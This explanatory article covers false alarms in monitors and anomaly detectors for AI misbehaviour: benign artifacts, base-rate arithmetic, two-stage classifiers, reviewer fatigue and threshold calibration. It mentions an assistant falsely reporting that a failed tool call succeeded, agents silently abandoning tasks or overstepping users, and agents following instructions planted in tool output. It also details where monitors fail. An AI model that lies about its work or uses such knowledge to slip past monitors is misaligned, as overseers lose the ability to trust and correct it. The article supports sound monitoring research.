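# False alarms from benign artifacts in anomaly detectors for AI misbehaviour

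## What anomaly detectors are and what sets them off by mistake

An anomaly detector is a program that builds a statistical picture of normal data and flags whatever lies far outside it. Banks use anomaly detectors to look for fraud, and network administrators use them to look for intruders. More recently, researchers have begun to apply them to AI models, hoping to catch misbehaviour, such as deception or sabotage, that no one thought to look for. But an AI model's conversations and action logs can also look abnormal for harmless reasons. A user may write in a language missing from the detector's data, a web service may go down halfway through a task, or an engineer may install a new version of the model. The detector may flag any of these. A flag on a harmless item is called a false alarm, or false positive, and someone has to investigate each one to find out that nothing was wrong.

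An anomaly detector is a type of monitor, a system that reads an AI model's inputs, outputs, reasoning or internal activity and flags some of it. Another type is the guard model, such as Meta's Llama Guard, which developers train on conversations labelled "safe" or "unsafe" to output the probability that a new conversation is unsafe. Developers fit an anomaly detector only to normal data, with no examples of misbehaviour, and it measures how much a new item differs from those data.

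Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, distinguish guard models, which classify whether a conversation is safe, from anomaly detectors, which check whether it resembles earlier data. In their main example, an AI assistant can call outside software, and in all the training data those calls succeed and are labelled "safe". Later a call fails, and the assistant tells the user that it worked. The guard model passes the conversation because such calls were always safe in its training data, while the anomaly detector flags it because the error message is unlike anything in its data.

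Anomaly detectors are appealing because nobody has to foresee the misbehaviour. A guard model needs labelled examples, and no one can label a kind of failure that has not happened yet. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a 2022 research note from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), made an early case for using anomaly detection this way. It describes a model that predicts what the cameras in a vault will show. Normally a diamond appears on camera because it is there, but a thief might swap in a fake or tamper with the cameras and leave the picture unchanged. ARC proposed checking whether the model predicts the picture for the usual reason, rather than listing every possible trick. Working detectors are cruder and measure how far a model's text or internal activity lies from a set of normal examples.

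### From a conversation to an alarm

The process starts with features, which are numbers that describe each item. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, took their features mostly from a language model's activations, the values of its internal units as it processes a text. They recorded these on a trusted set of easy questions, where they knew the model was behaving normally.

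Next comes a score. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance of a new item from the centre of the normal data, scaled by how much those data vary in each direction. If μ is the average of the normal features and Σ their covariance (a table of how they vary, separately and together), the distance of a new item x is

√((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)).

The scaling strongly affects false alarms, because a change in a feature that hardly varies among normal items adds much more to the score than an equal change in a feature that varies widely. If every conversation in the normal data uses the same formatting, a harmless change of formatting can count as a large distance. Another common score is perplexity, which measures how unlikely a text is according to a language model.

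The developers then pick a threshold, the score above which the monitor raises a flag. Feng and colleagues set theirs so that only 1% of safe, familiar conversations scored above it. The developers also decide what happens after a flag. The system might block the response, discard the episode from training, or send it to a person or another AI model for review. If the reviewer finds nothing wrong, the developers can add the item to the normal data so that similar items score lower in future.

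### Counting the mistakes

Suppose that a monitor reads 1,000 conversations, of which 100 are harmful. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Benign | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all items that are harmful (100 out of 1,000, or 10%). Recall is the share of harmful items that the monitor flags (80 out of 100, or 80%). The false-positive rate is the share of benign items that it flags (45 out of 900, or 5%). Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful (80 out of 125, or 64%).

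The false-positive rate is easy to confuse with the share of alarms that are false. In the table, the false-positive rate is 5%, but 36% of alarms are false, and the gap widens quickly when misbehaviour is rarer than one conversation in ten. Terms also vary between papers. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a test of language models as monitors, calls the false-positive rate the "false alarm rate" and reports a "miss rate" (20% in the table) instead of recall.

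These figures describe one monitor on one set of data. Dataset shift is any difference between the data developers used to build or test a detector and the data it processes in use. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) give everyday examples in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*: scans from a different hospital's machines, lane markings in a different city, and speech in a different accent. Researchers call items from outside the original data "out-of-distribution", whether or not anything is wrong with them. Some false alarms occur without any shift, because even a fixed set of normal data contains rare items.

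### Kinds of benign artifact

A benign artifact is an unusual trace that innocent processing or circumstances leave in the data a monitor reads. Some artifacts are in the file or text itself. Saving a JPEG image a second time changes its pixel values, though most people wouldn't see a difference. Translating a conversation replaces nearly every word but keeps the meaning, which is why Feng and colleagues used safe conversations in Swahili to test for false alarms. A log that reaches a storage limit loses the closing entries that complete logs have.

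Formatting can change without the user doing anything. Between Meta's Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 models, the standard template around each user's prompt gained a default block of system text. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) moved a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations, from one release to the other, and the share of benign prompts it flagged more than doubled. The model's weights also changed between the releases, and Shire and Kim did not separate the two effects. They trained their probe on labelled prompts, so it is a guard model and not an anomaly detector. But both kinds of detector compare a score with a fixed threshold, so a drift in scores can cause false alarms in either.

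Media forensics, which examines images, audio and video for the faint traces that tampering leaves, has dealt with this type of artifact for much longer than AI monitoring has. Messaging apps and websites routinely resize and recompress files, which can leave other traces and blur those left by tampering. A forensic detector therefore has to tell malicious processing from ordinary processing, and a monitor of AI misbehaviour faces much the same task.

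Other artifacts come from the system itself, and a new version of the model is probably the most disruptive. Shire and Kim set their probe's threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts, then replaced the model without changing the probe or threshold. In the worst of 18 comparisons, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The probe's AUROC, the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random benign one, changed by at most 0.0058 across all 18. In the worst case, harmful and benign scores had drifted upwards together, so the probe still ranked prompts almost as well, but more benign prompts scored above the old threshold. Scores can also drift downwards. When Mistral's 7B Instruct model went from version 0.1 to 0.2, false positives fell to about a twentieth of their earlier level, and recall dropped from 74% to 37%.

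Not every update does this. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) found that probes mostly kept working after quantization, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision, but that further training often made them stale. But Duan's criteria for staleness are based on AUROC, and Shire and Kim report that those criteria would have missed all 18 of their cases.

The machinery also produces numerical noise, a subtler artifact. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from Thinking Machines, gives an extreme example in which adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, while subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. Inside a language model, the order of addition depends partly on how many requests the server is processing together, so the same prompt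 can produce different text at busy and quiet times, even with random sampling turned off. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which 1,000 runs of a single prompt produced 80 different outputs.

Karvonen and colleagues wanted to check whether a company that rents out an AI model is really running the model it advertises, without accusing an honest company whose chips round differently. They collect scores from several honest set-ups and flag only what falls outside the combined range. For one of their models, however, allowing for two types of chip widened that range enough to make a small but real change of settings harder to detect. Differences between chips do not always matter. When Shire and Kim ran one model on two types of chip, the activations matched exactly at only 1 of 17 layers, yet the probe's false-positive rate changed by less than a third of a percent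 of its value.

Finally, some artifacts come from circumstances. In the earlier example of the failed function call, the error message makes the conversation unfamiliar before the assistant lies. An assistant that honestly reported the failure would have received the same error message, and might well set off the same alarm. *TraceAegis* (2025), which describes an anomaly detector for AI agents, calls such events "non-malicious deviations", in which a tool returns something illogical or implausible without anyone intending harm.

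A legitimate task can also be unusual enough to cause a false alarm. According to *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a study of network intrusion detection, false positives in practice are rarely random and come from real work that resembles an attack. Its simulated logs include engineers using emergency access to fix an outage, launches of new services, nightly backups that read huge amounts of data, and harmless programs that have never run on the network before. In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026), language models that searched system logs for attacks also flagged a lot of benign activity, and their explanations suggest that strange names and high volumes of activity triggered the false alarms.

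### Unusual, wrong and harmful

An anomaly detector measures only how unusual something is, which is different from whether it is wrong or harmful. A service launch is unusual, but there is nothing wrong with it. When a model slips on a routine sum, the error is ordinary and usually harmless. Code that steals passwords may be free of errors and look much like other code. The detector's usefulness depends on how much unusual behaviour overlaps with the behaviour people care about.

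*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022; AAAI 2023) examines the overlap between unusual and wrong in image classifiers, where it is easy to check whether an answer is right. It defines a model's scope as the set of inputs the model answers correctly, and argues that a monitor should reject everything outside that scope. Researchers commonly test instead whether monitors reject inputs from outside the training distribution. The two tests can give different results. A model may handle an unfamiliar input correctly, so rejecting that input is a false alarm. It may also fail on a familiar input, and a detector of unfamiliarity will miss that error.

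Whoever builds the test also has to choose where "unfamiliar" begins. Guérin and colleagues brightened a set of test photographs step by step, and the classifier's accuracy fell from 94% on the originals to 80%, 55% and then 38%. The pictures don't clearly stop being normal at any one step.

Guérin and colleagues used three standard image collections as normal data and paired each with nine sets of unusual images: three with new kinds of object, three with changes of brightness, blur or pixelation, and three with deliberate attacks. They tested two classifiers on each pairing, giving 54 scenarios. They then simulated a perfect anomaly detector by using the known labels to reject every unusual image and accept every normal one, and counted how many of the classifier's errors it caught.

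It did worse than one might expect of a perfect detector. Even with new kinds of object, which the classifier cannot get right, the detector typically missed more than 7% of the errors, because the classifier made those errors on familiar images. It missed more with altered images and attacks, and it also rejected many correct answers. For example, the experiments used the third level of brightness, at which the classifier was still right 55% of the time, so more than half of the flags on those brightened images would have been false alarms.

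Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors and found that their ranking depended on the test. A monitor called Outside-the-Box was clearly the best at catching errors (though not at avoiding false alarms), but the standard test for unfamiliarity did not show this. A developer who relied on that test could easily choose the wrong monitor. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which deals with vision systems for landing aircraft, also distinguishes unfamiliarity from error and treats unfamiliarity as a rough proxy for error at best.

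Real detectors' scores are also imperfect measures of unfamiliarity itself. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Its training had not required it to tell dogs from cats, so its features for the two overlapped. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance. Scores based on a classifier's uncertainty also have the opposite weakness, since a familiar but ambiguous image can score like an unfamiliar one.

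Anomaly detectors could still be useful for catching AI misbehaviour. Image classifiers are a much simpler case, and a developer worried about a catastrophe may accept many false alarms to catch one unforeseen failure. But if a threshold flags 1% of familiar, safe conversations, developers can't tell how many unfamiliar, safe ones it will flag unless they include benign artifacts in the test.

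## How rare misbehaviour turns a low error rate into mostly false alarms

Even if developers have included benign artifacts in their tests and their monitor flags only 1% of benign sessions, most of its flags could be false. When misbehaviour is rare, there are so many more benign sessions than harmful ones that 1% of the benign sessions can far outnumber all the harmful ones.

### From error rates to precision

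Let b be the base rate, r the recall and f the false-positive rate. Then r × b is the share of all sessions that are harmful and set off the monitor, and f × (1 − b) is the share that are benign and set it off. Precision is the true flags divided by all the flags:

precision = (r × b) / (r × b + f × (1 − b)).

This is a case of Bayes' rule, which turns the chance of a flag given harm into the chance of harm given a flag.

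If a monitor with a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1% checks a million sessions, of which 1 in 10,000 is harmful, it flags 80 of the 100 harmful sessions and 9,999 of the 999,900 benign ones. (These numbers are invented too.) That makes 10,079 flags, of which 80 are true, so precision is about 0.8%. The table shows the effect of changing one number at a time.

| Change | True flags | False flags | Precision |
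|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 9,999 | 0.8% |
| Recall rises to 100% | 100 | 9,999 | 1.0% |
| False-positive rate falls to 0.1% | 80 | 1,000 | 7.4% |
| False-positive rate falls to 0.008% | 80 | 80 | 50% |
| Base rate rises to 1 in 100 | 8,000 | 9,900 | 45% |

Even perfect recall would barely raise precision. With 80 true flags and 999,900 benign sessions, half of all flags would be true only if the false-positive rate f were 80 / 999,900, or about 0.008%, which is one benign session in 12,500. The base rate matters just as much, and for AI misbehaviour it is usually a guess. If it were actually 1 in 100,000, precision would fall about tenfold again.

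A flag from this monitor is still strong evidence. It is 80 times as likely on a harmful session as on a benign one, so it multiplies the odds of harm by 80. But the odds before the flag were 1 to 9,999, so the flag raises them only to 80 to 9,999, a probability of about 0.8%.

### Axelsson's argument about intruders

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) applied this reasoning to software that looks for intruders on computer networks. He imagined a small installation with a couple of dozen users that writes a million log records a day. He treated every ten records as one event, which gives 100,000 events a day, and assumed two intrusions a day, each affecting one event.

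Even if a detector caught every intrusion, a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 would make a third of its alarms false. With a more realistic recall of 70%, about 42% would be false. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, the detector would raise 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones, and Axelsson wrote that by then no one would care when the alarm went off. Axelsson concluded that a detector is limited more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognise intrusions.

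Axelsson's arithmetic is sound, but his required false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 depends on his assumption that a lone security officer would stop trusting the alarms if about half of them were false. Nobody had tested this on security staff, so he relied on studies of operators in places like power stations and paper mills. If the false-positive rate were ten times higher, the officer would get about ten false alarms a day along with one or two real ones, and one person could probably read them all. Axelsson accepted that there might be time to investigate every alarm, but believed the officer would soon learn to ignore them anyway.

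The result also depends on what counts as one event. Axelsson acknowledged that an intruder posing as a legitimate user may leave traces in many events, which gives a detector more chances to catch the intruder. He also had little evidence on real detectors. He found only one suitable study of anomaly detectors, and their false-positive rates were at least ten times his target. A few detectors of other kinds came close to it.

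In a large test run for the US military, detectors caught far fewer attacks when the attacks were new to them, but their false alarms did not increase. Axelsson suspected that the testers had varied the attacks but not the harmless background traffic. If so, the test included no harmless traffic that was new to the detectors, so it did not measure whether unfamiliar benign artifacts would cause false alarms.

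The same calculation applies to anomaly detectors for AI agents. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, built one to find agents that quietly leave a task unfinished. They fitted it only to successful runs and set it to flag 10% of them, and at that setting it caught 63% of the failures. A quarter of its flags are correct if 5% of runs fail, but only 6% are correct if 1% of runs fail.

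### Long sessions

An agent's session can contain hundreds of steps, and some monitors check every one. If a benign step has a chance f of causing a false alarm, it passes with a chance of 1 − f, and n independent steps all pass with a chance of (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance of at least one false alarm in the session is therefore

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If each step independently has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a benign session is about 10% for 10 steps, 39% for 50 and 63% for 100. Keeping that chance to 1% for a 50-step session would require a false alarm rate of about 0.02% per step.

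The steps in a real session are not independent, however. If a monitor flags a session because it is in Swahili, it will probably flag step 40 for the same reason as step 1, so false alarms are concentrated in fewer sessions. With a false-alarm rate of 1% per step, the share of 50-step sessions containing a false alarm could be as low as 1%, if the same sessions set off the monitor at every step, or as high as 50%, if no session sets it off more than once.

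Developers can avoid some of this by setting the threshold on whole sessions. Naagarajan and Streif score each run by its most unusual step and set the threshold so that 10% of successful runs, rather than 10% of steps, score above it. A run much longer than those successful runs would still have more chances to cross it.

### A second look at each flag

A second monitor can also cut false alarms by checking whatever the first one flags. If the first flags a share f₁ of benign items, and the second confirms a share f₂ of those flags, the combined false-positive rate is f₁ × f₂. Recall shrinks in the same way, because the second monitor also rejects some true flags.

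Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives figures for such a system. Claude Code is a coding agent, and in auto mode a classifier checks its riskier actions before they run. The first stage makes a quick yes-or-no decision, erring towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about that action at more length. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone had a false-positive rate of 8.5%, and the two together had 0.4%, so about one in 21 of the first stage's false alarms remained after the second. Adding the second stage also raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%, measured on only 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped what its user wanted. Even at a false-positive rate of 0.4%, a session with 100 independent checks would have about a one-in-three chance of at least one false alarm.

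The multiplication is only right if f₂ is measured on the first monitor's false alarms, not on benign items in general. If two monitors each flag 1% of benign sessions and their false alarms are independent, the pair will flag 0.01%, or about 100 sessions in a million. Now suppose that one in ten of the first monitor's false alarms comes from garbled tool output, which always sets off the second monitor. The second monitor then flags about 11% of the first's false alarms, and the pair flags nearly 1,100 benign sessions in a million. If the two monitors always react to the same artifacts, the second removes no false alarms.

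Both of Anthropic's stages read the same input, apart from a final instruction. The measured 0.4% already includes any mistakes the stages shared on the traffic used for the measurement, but a new kind of artifact could cause both to make the same mistake. A second stage that reads something different, such as the server's record of what happened, seems less likely to repeat the first stage's mistake.

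### What benchmark scores leave out

Accuracy, the share of all items a monitor classifies correctly, is close to useless when misbehaviour is rare. The monitor in the example classifies 99.0% of sessions correctly, but a monitor that never flags anything would classify 99.99% correctly.

On a benchmark with equal numbers of harmful and benign sessions, the same monitor would have a precision of 99% and an F1 score of 0.88. (F1 combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1.) On the million sessions, with the same recall and false-positive rate, its F1 is 0.016.

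AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate, so researchers like it for comparing detectors. But it can hide a jump in false alarms at a fixed threshold, as it did with Shire and Kim's probe.

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examined eleven published evaluations of detectors of compromised or abnormal behaviour in AI agents. In test sets that mixed normal and abnormal cases, 16% to 86% of cases were abnormal, and no evaluation varied that share. The paper also tested several new detectors trained on labelled attacks. One had a respectable AUROC of 0.879. At a threshold chosen to catch 80% of the attacks in its training data, and with 2% of sessions under attack, its precision would be 7.6%, or about 12 false alarms for each correct one.

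Even that figure depended on which benign sessions were in the test. The detector flagged 12% of ordinary benign sessions and 39% of "hard negatives", harmless sessions that are difficult to tell from attacks. At the same 2% attack rate, precision would be 11.7% if all the benign sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if they were all hard negatives. Real use may include many more hard negatives than a benchmark does.

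Abbasi and colleagues also tested AlignmentCheck, a released monitor that asks a language model whether each action serves the user's goal and flags the session if any action doesn't. On the same recorded sessions, its AUROC was nearly identical with a Llama model (0.930) and with Claude Sonnet 5.5 (0.934). But at the monitor's standard setting, the Llama version flagged 17% of benign sessions and the Claude version flagged 4%. If 2% of sessions were attacks, precision would be 10% for the Llama version and 32% for the Claude version. On a second benchmark, the Claude version did worse than the Llama version.

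Benchmark rankings can reverse when the target is rare. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), a study of detectors for AI-generated images, compared a single detector with an ensemble, which pools the scores of several. The ensemble looked better on the benchmark, but its false-positive rate was 9.4 times the single detector's. If 1% of images were AI-generated, the single detector's precision would be 57% and the ensemble's 13%.

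Some researchers prefer the area under the precision-recall curve, which takes the base rate into account. However, *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) showed that it is not generally better than the area under the ROC curve for comparing models when one class is rare, and that it can unduly favour improvements for groups in which positive cases are more common. It is simpler to report recall and the false-positive rate at the threshold people will use, and to calculate precision from them for a stated base rate. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of monitors that try to predict misbehaviour, reports precision this way.

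### When a doubtful flag is worth reading

A flag can deserve attention even when it is probably false. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the example of a bank that refuses a large credit card payment that is most likely legitimate, because an annoyed customer costs the bank much less than a large fraud.

The general rule is to choose whichever action has the lower expected cost. Let p be the probability that an item is harmful, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Leaving the item alone has an expected cost of p × (cost of a miss), and flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm). Flagging is the better choice when

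p ≥ cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss).

If a miss is 999 times as bad as a false alarm, the monitor should flag anything with at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of being harmful.

Human reviewers spend time on true flags as well as false ones, so a simpler test is whether p times the loss prevented by reviewing a true flag exceeds the price of a review. At $20 each, reviewing all 10,079 flags in the example would cost $201,580 and find 80 harmful sessions, which is worthwhile if each discovery saves more than about $2,520. Stopping an agent that is about to leak a customer database would easily save that much, unlike discovering that an agent was rude to a customer.

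So the rule can justify a great many false alarms, provided the harm is serious and someone can still prevent it. The detectors that Abbasi and colleagues tested score only finished sessions, so they could find a hijacked agent but not stop it, which makes each catch less valuable. More false alarms are acceptable when each one causes little disruption. When Anthropic's classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for another way to do the task, so a false alarm typically causes one retry. The same error rate would be much harder to accept if every false alarm ended the session.

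The rule is hard to apply because flags just above the threshold are usually less likely to be true than flags far above it, so a batch can be worth reading on average and still include many flags that aren't. The rule also needs probabilities, which a Mahalanobis distance doesn't provide. A classifier may output probabilities, but they will be wrong if harm is rarer in use than in its training data.

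Elkan proved that a classifier's odds can be corrected for a change in base rate by multiplying them by the new base-rate odds and dividing by the old ones. Suppose a classifier trained on equal numbers of harmful and benign sessions gives one session a 99% chance of being harmful, or odds of 99 to 1. If only 1 session in 10,000 is harmful when the classifier is deployed, the odds drop to 99 to 9,999, or a probability of about 1%. But the proof assumes that only the base rate has changed. If benign sessions now contain an artifact that was absent from training, the corrected probability can still be wrong.

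### Reviewers' time and attention

The cost rule applies to each flag separately and assumes that someone is always free to read it. If the million sessions arrived every day and a reviewer could read 50 flags a day, reading all the flags would take about 200 people. A team of ten could read 500, and if they picked them at random they would find about four of the 80 harmful sessions. They should find more by reading the highest-scoring flags first. Naagarajan and Streif recommend using their detector to rank runs for review, with a threshold that matches the number of alerts a team can handle.

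People may also read alarms less carefully when most are false, a problem known as alarm fatigue. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) describes how the American retailer Target lost customers' card data in 2013 after its staff ignored a correct alarm about the malware responsible. In the paper's survey of 20 security workers, 12 agreed that most intrusion detection systems produce an overwhelming number of alerts, and four disagreed. But the paper also cites an earlier study in which security staff did not see false alarms as a major problem. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) studied 12 security staff sorting real alarms and found that 83% of their decisions were correct, though they rarely justified them correctly.

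Hospital evidence is also mixed. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 396,011 monitor alarms from three Swedish hospitals, about 85% of them for technical faults such as a loose sensor. An extra 128 alarms an hour was associated with a typical response to severe alarms that was only one second slower. For milder alarms, fewer than five extra alarms an hour were associated with the same delay. Staff evidently kept responding to the alarms they thought most urgent. The study could not identify which alarms were false, so it doesn't show how staff respond as the share of false alarms grows.

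The closest test to AI oversight is reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research firm had 1,053 paid testers work with the coding agent, which asked them to approve its actions, and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because most testers approved the command even early on. The testers might have taken more care with their own projects, and Anthropic was using the result to argue for automated checks over manual approval.

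Psychologists have studied a related effect in people who search images for a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, the original experiment found that people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were much more willing to answer "absent", but their ability to tell targets from other things did not clearly decline. The shift may be exaggerated, because smaller studies tended to report larger effects and because it was stronger when people learned after each image whether they were right, which reviewers at work seldom do.

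If reading flagged transcripts resembles searching images, a system with a more sensitive monitor could catch less harm. The monitor in the example has a recall of 80% and a precision of about 1%. If its reviewers miss 30% of the harmful sessions it flags, the whole system catches 56% of all harmful sessions. With a stricter monitor that has a recall of 65% and a precision of 50%, reviewers might miss only 7%, and the system would catch 60%. These figures are only an illustration, because reading a transcript is a different task from glancing at an X-ray.

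Practice may help reviewers stay alert. In experiments that Caruso and colleagues describe, short bursts of searching with many targets and immediate feedback made people more willing to report targets when they became rare again. A team that reviews AI transcripts could try this by mixing in known harmful examples and immediately telling reviewers which ones they missed.

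## Setting an alarm threshold from benign data

Once a team knows how many false alarms it can tolerate, it has to set a threshold that keeps the monitor within that limit. The usual method needs no examples of misbehaviour. The developers collect benign sessions that they did not use to build the detector, score each one, and pick a threshold that only a small share α of the scores exceed. This threshold is the (1 − α) quantile of the scores. With 10,000 benign sessions and an α of 1%, 100 of the scores lie above it. The monitor then flags any new session that scores above the threshold. Feng and colleagues arrived at their 1% this way.

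Developers need fresh benign sessions to set the threshold because a detector tends to give lower scores to the data used to build it. A threshold based on those data would be too low, so the monitor would flag more new sessions than intended.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) points out that in practice reviewers' capacity determines α. If a team can read 500 flags a day out of a million sessions, α is 0.05%. The team's limit covers true flags as well as false ones, but when misbehaviour is rare nearly all flags are false, so the difference hardly matters. Unlike a target for precision, a limit on α can be set without knowing the base rate of misbehaviour.

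### How much benign data it takes

Suppose a monitor flags none of n independent benign sessions. Its false-positive rate may still be above zero, because n sessions might be too few to include one that sets it off. If the true rate is θ, the chance of seeing no flags is (1 − θ)ⁿ. Painsky (2022), in *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events*, finds the highest plausible θ by setting this chance to 5%:

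(1 − θ)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − θ) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small θ, ln(1 − θ) is close to −θ, so θ ≈ 3/n. If n benign sessions produce no false alarms, the developers can be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is at most about 3/n.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the same rule to surgeons who had never had a disastrous complication in some procedure. After 100 operations without one, the true risk could still be as high as 3%. For a monitor, supporting a false-positive rate of 1% takes about 300 benign sessions without a false alarm, 0.1% takes 3,000, and 0.01% takes 30,000. The monitor in the earlier example needed a rate of 0.008% for half its flags to be true, and supporting that would take about 37,500 sessions.

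The same bound applies if the developers set the threshold at the highest score in their benign set. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested monitors that read AI agents' activations, and calculated that bounding the false alarm rate at 10% this way takes at least 29 independent benign cases, and bounding it at 5% takes at least 59. With so few cases, a single odd one can push the threshold above the scores of most harmful sessions. With more cases, the threshold can be lower. For a 10% target, Gao's rule allowed 4 out of 100 benign cases to exceed the threshold, and 27 out of 372.

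Gao's rule is stricter than the plain quantile, which would have allowed about 10 out of 100. The plain quantile meets its target only on average, over all the benign sets the developers might have collected. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) shows how far the false-positive rate can be from the target with a single set. For n benign items and a target rate of α, the monitor's actual false-positive rate follows a Beta distribution with parameters ℓ and n + 1 − ℓ, where ℓ is (n + 1) × α rounded down. A threshold based on 100 benign items and meant to flag 10% therefore has about a 1 in 20 chance of flagging more than 15%. With 1,600 items, the rate is very unlikely to exceed 12%, but a threshold meant to flag 1% can still flag more than 1.5%.

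The typical error in the false alarm rate depends mainly on how many benign sessions lie above the threshold. With about 10, the actual rate is typically off by a third of the target, and with 100, by a tenth. At a target rate of 0.01%, it takes a million benign sessions to get 100 above the threshold.

These formulas count only independent items. Steps from the same session are not independent, and neither are repeated attempts at the same task. On a test of agents that use websites, Gao had only 23 independent benign tasks for calibration, too few even for a 10% rate, so the monitor had no threshold and never raised an alarm. Gao notes that reporting this as a false-positive rate of zero would be wrong.

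A well-supported threshold can also be useless. One of Gao's monitors had an AUROC of 0.92, but at a threshold set for a 5% false-positive rate, it caught none of the 38 cases in which an agent obeyed instructions that an attacker had planted in its data.

### Scores that are too coarse

Sometimes no amount of benign data can bring the false alarm rate low enough, because the monitor's scores are too coarse. Pramod and colleagues tested language models that read an agent's session and rated its suspiciousness from 1 to 10. If a share φ of benign sessions gets a 10, any threshold that flags anything has a false alarm rate of at least φ. More benign sessions would make the estimate of φ more accurate but wouldn't lower φ itself.

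In one of their tests, a tool returned text containing planted instructions. In the benign sessions, the agent refused the instructions and finished the user's task. A monitor that read every message and judged the tasks' purpose gave so many of these sessions its top score that its false-positive rate could not go below 63%. For another monitor, the minimum was 86%. Each rating was the average of five answers, which makes the scale finer, but a session that gets five 10s still gets the top score.

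Both monitors were probably reacting to the planted text, which was there whether or not the agent obeyed it. The same language model did far better when Pramod and colleagues asked it to rate only the agent's current action, catching 99.7% of the harmful sessions with a false-positive rate of at most 10%.

### Conformal p-values

A threshold only sorts sessions into flagged and unflagged. A conformal p-value also measures how unusual each session is compared with the benign set, or calibration set. If higher scores are more unusual and the calibration set has n scores, then

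p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new one) / (n + 1).

Suppose that ten benign sessions have these scores:

1.2, 1.5, 1.7, 1.9, 2.0, 2.3, 2.4, 2.8, 3.1, 4.6.

If a new session scores 3.0, two of the ten calibration scores are at least as high, so p is 3/11, or about 0.27. If it scores 5.0, none are, so p is 1/11, or about 0.09, the lowest value possible with ten scores. Flagging every session with a p-value of α or less is the quantile method with a small correction for the size of the calibration set. Because p is never below 1/(n + 1), the monitor cannot flag anything at an α of 1% until the set has 99 sessions, or at 0.01% until it has 9,999.

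If the new session is benign and comes from the same source as the other ten, each of the 11 is equally likely to have the highest score, so the new one has a 1 in 11 chance. In general, conformal p-values guarantee that a benign session has at most an α chance of getting a p-value of α or less. Like the guarantee for the plain quantile, this one holds on average over calibration sets, so 9,999 sessions are enough here, while 95% confidence takes about 30,000.

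*Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026), which describes software for this method, notes that the guarantee is largely independent of the scoring model. The guarantee therefore does not cover recall. A detector that assigned random scores would also satisfy it, but would flag harmful sessions no more often than benign ones.

The argument also requires the new benign sessions to be exchangeable with the calibration sessions, meaning that shuffling them together would not change the probabilities. Benign artifacts break this condition. Suppose a new log format adds 2 to every score. The ten benign sessions would then score between 3.2 and 6.6, and three would exceed the old maximum of 4.6. A monitor designed to flag 1 benign session in 11 would instead flag about 3 in 10.

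Gao found a gap of this kind in the test with planted instructions. Each case consisted of ten attempts at one task, and a case had a false alarm if the monitor flagged any attempt in which the agent had not carried out the instructions. Thresholds meant to give false alarms in at most 10% of cases gave them in 18.7% to 20%, depending on the monitor. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the chance of a rate of 18.7% or more would have been only about 0.2%. The test used different tasks from the calibration set, which may explain the gap.

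Pramod and colleagues saw a bigger jump in false alarms when they changed the kind of benign session. They took sessions in which a user leads an agent towards something harmful, and rewrote them so that the agent refuses at the first harmful step. Monitors set to flag at most 10% of ordinary benign sessions flagged 28% to 48% of these rewritten sessions with most of the language models tested.

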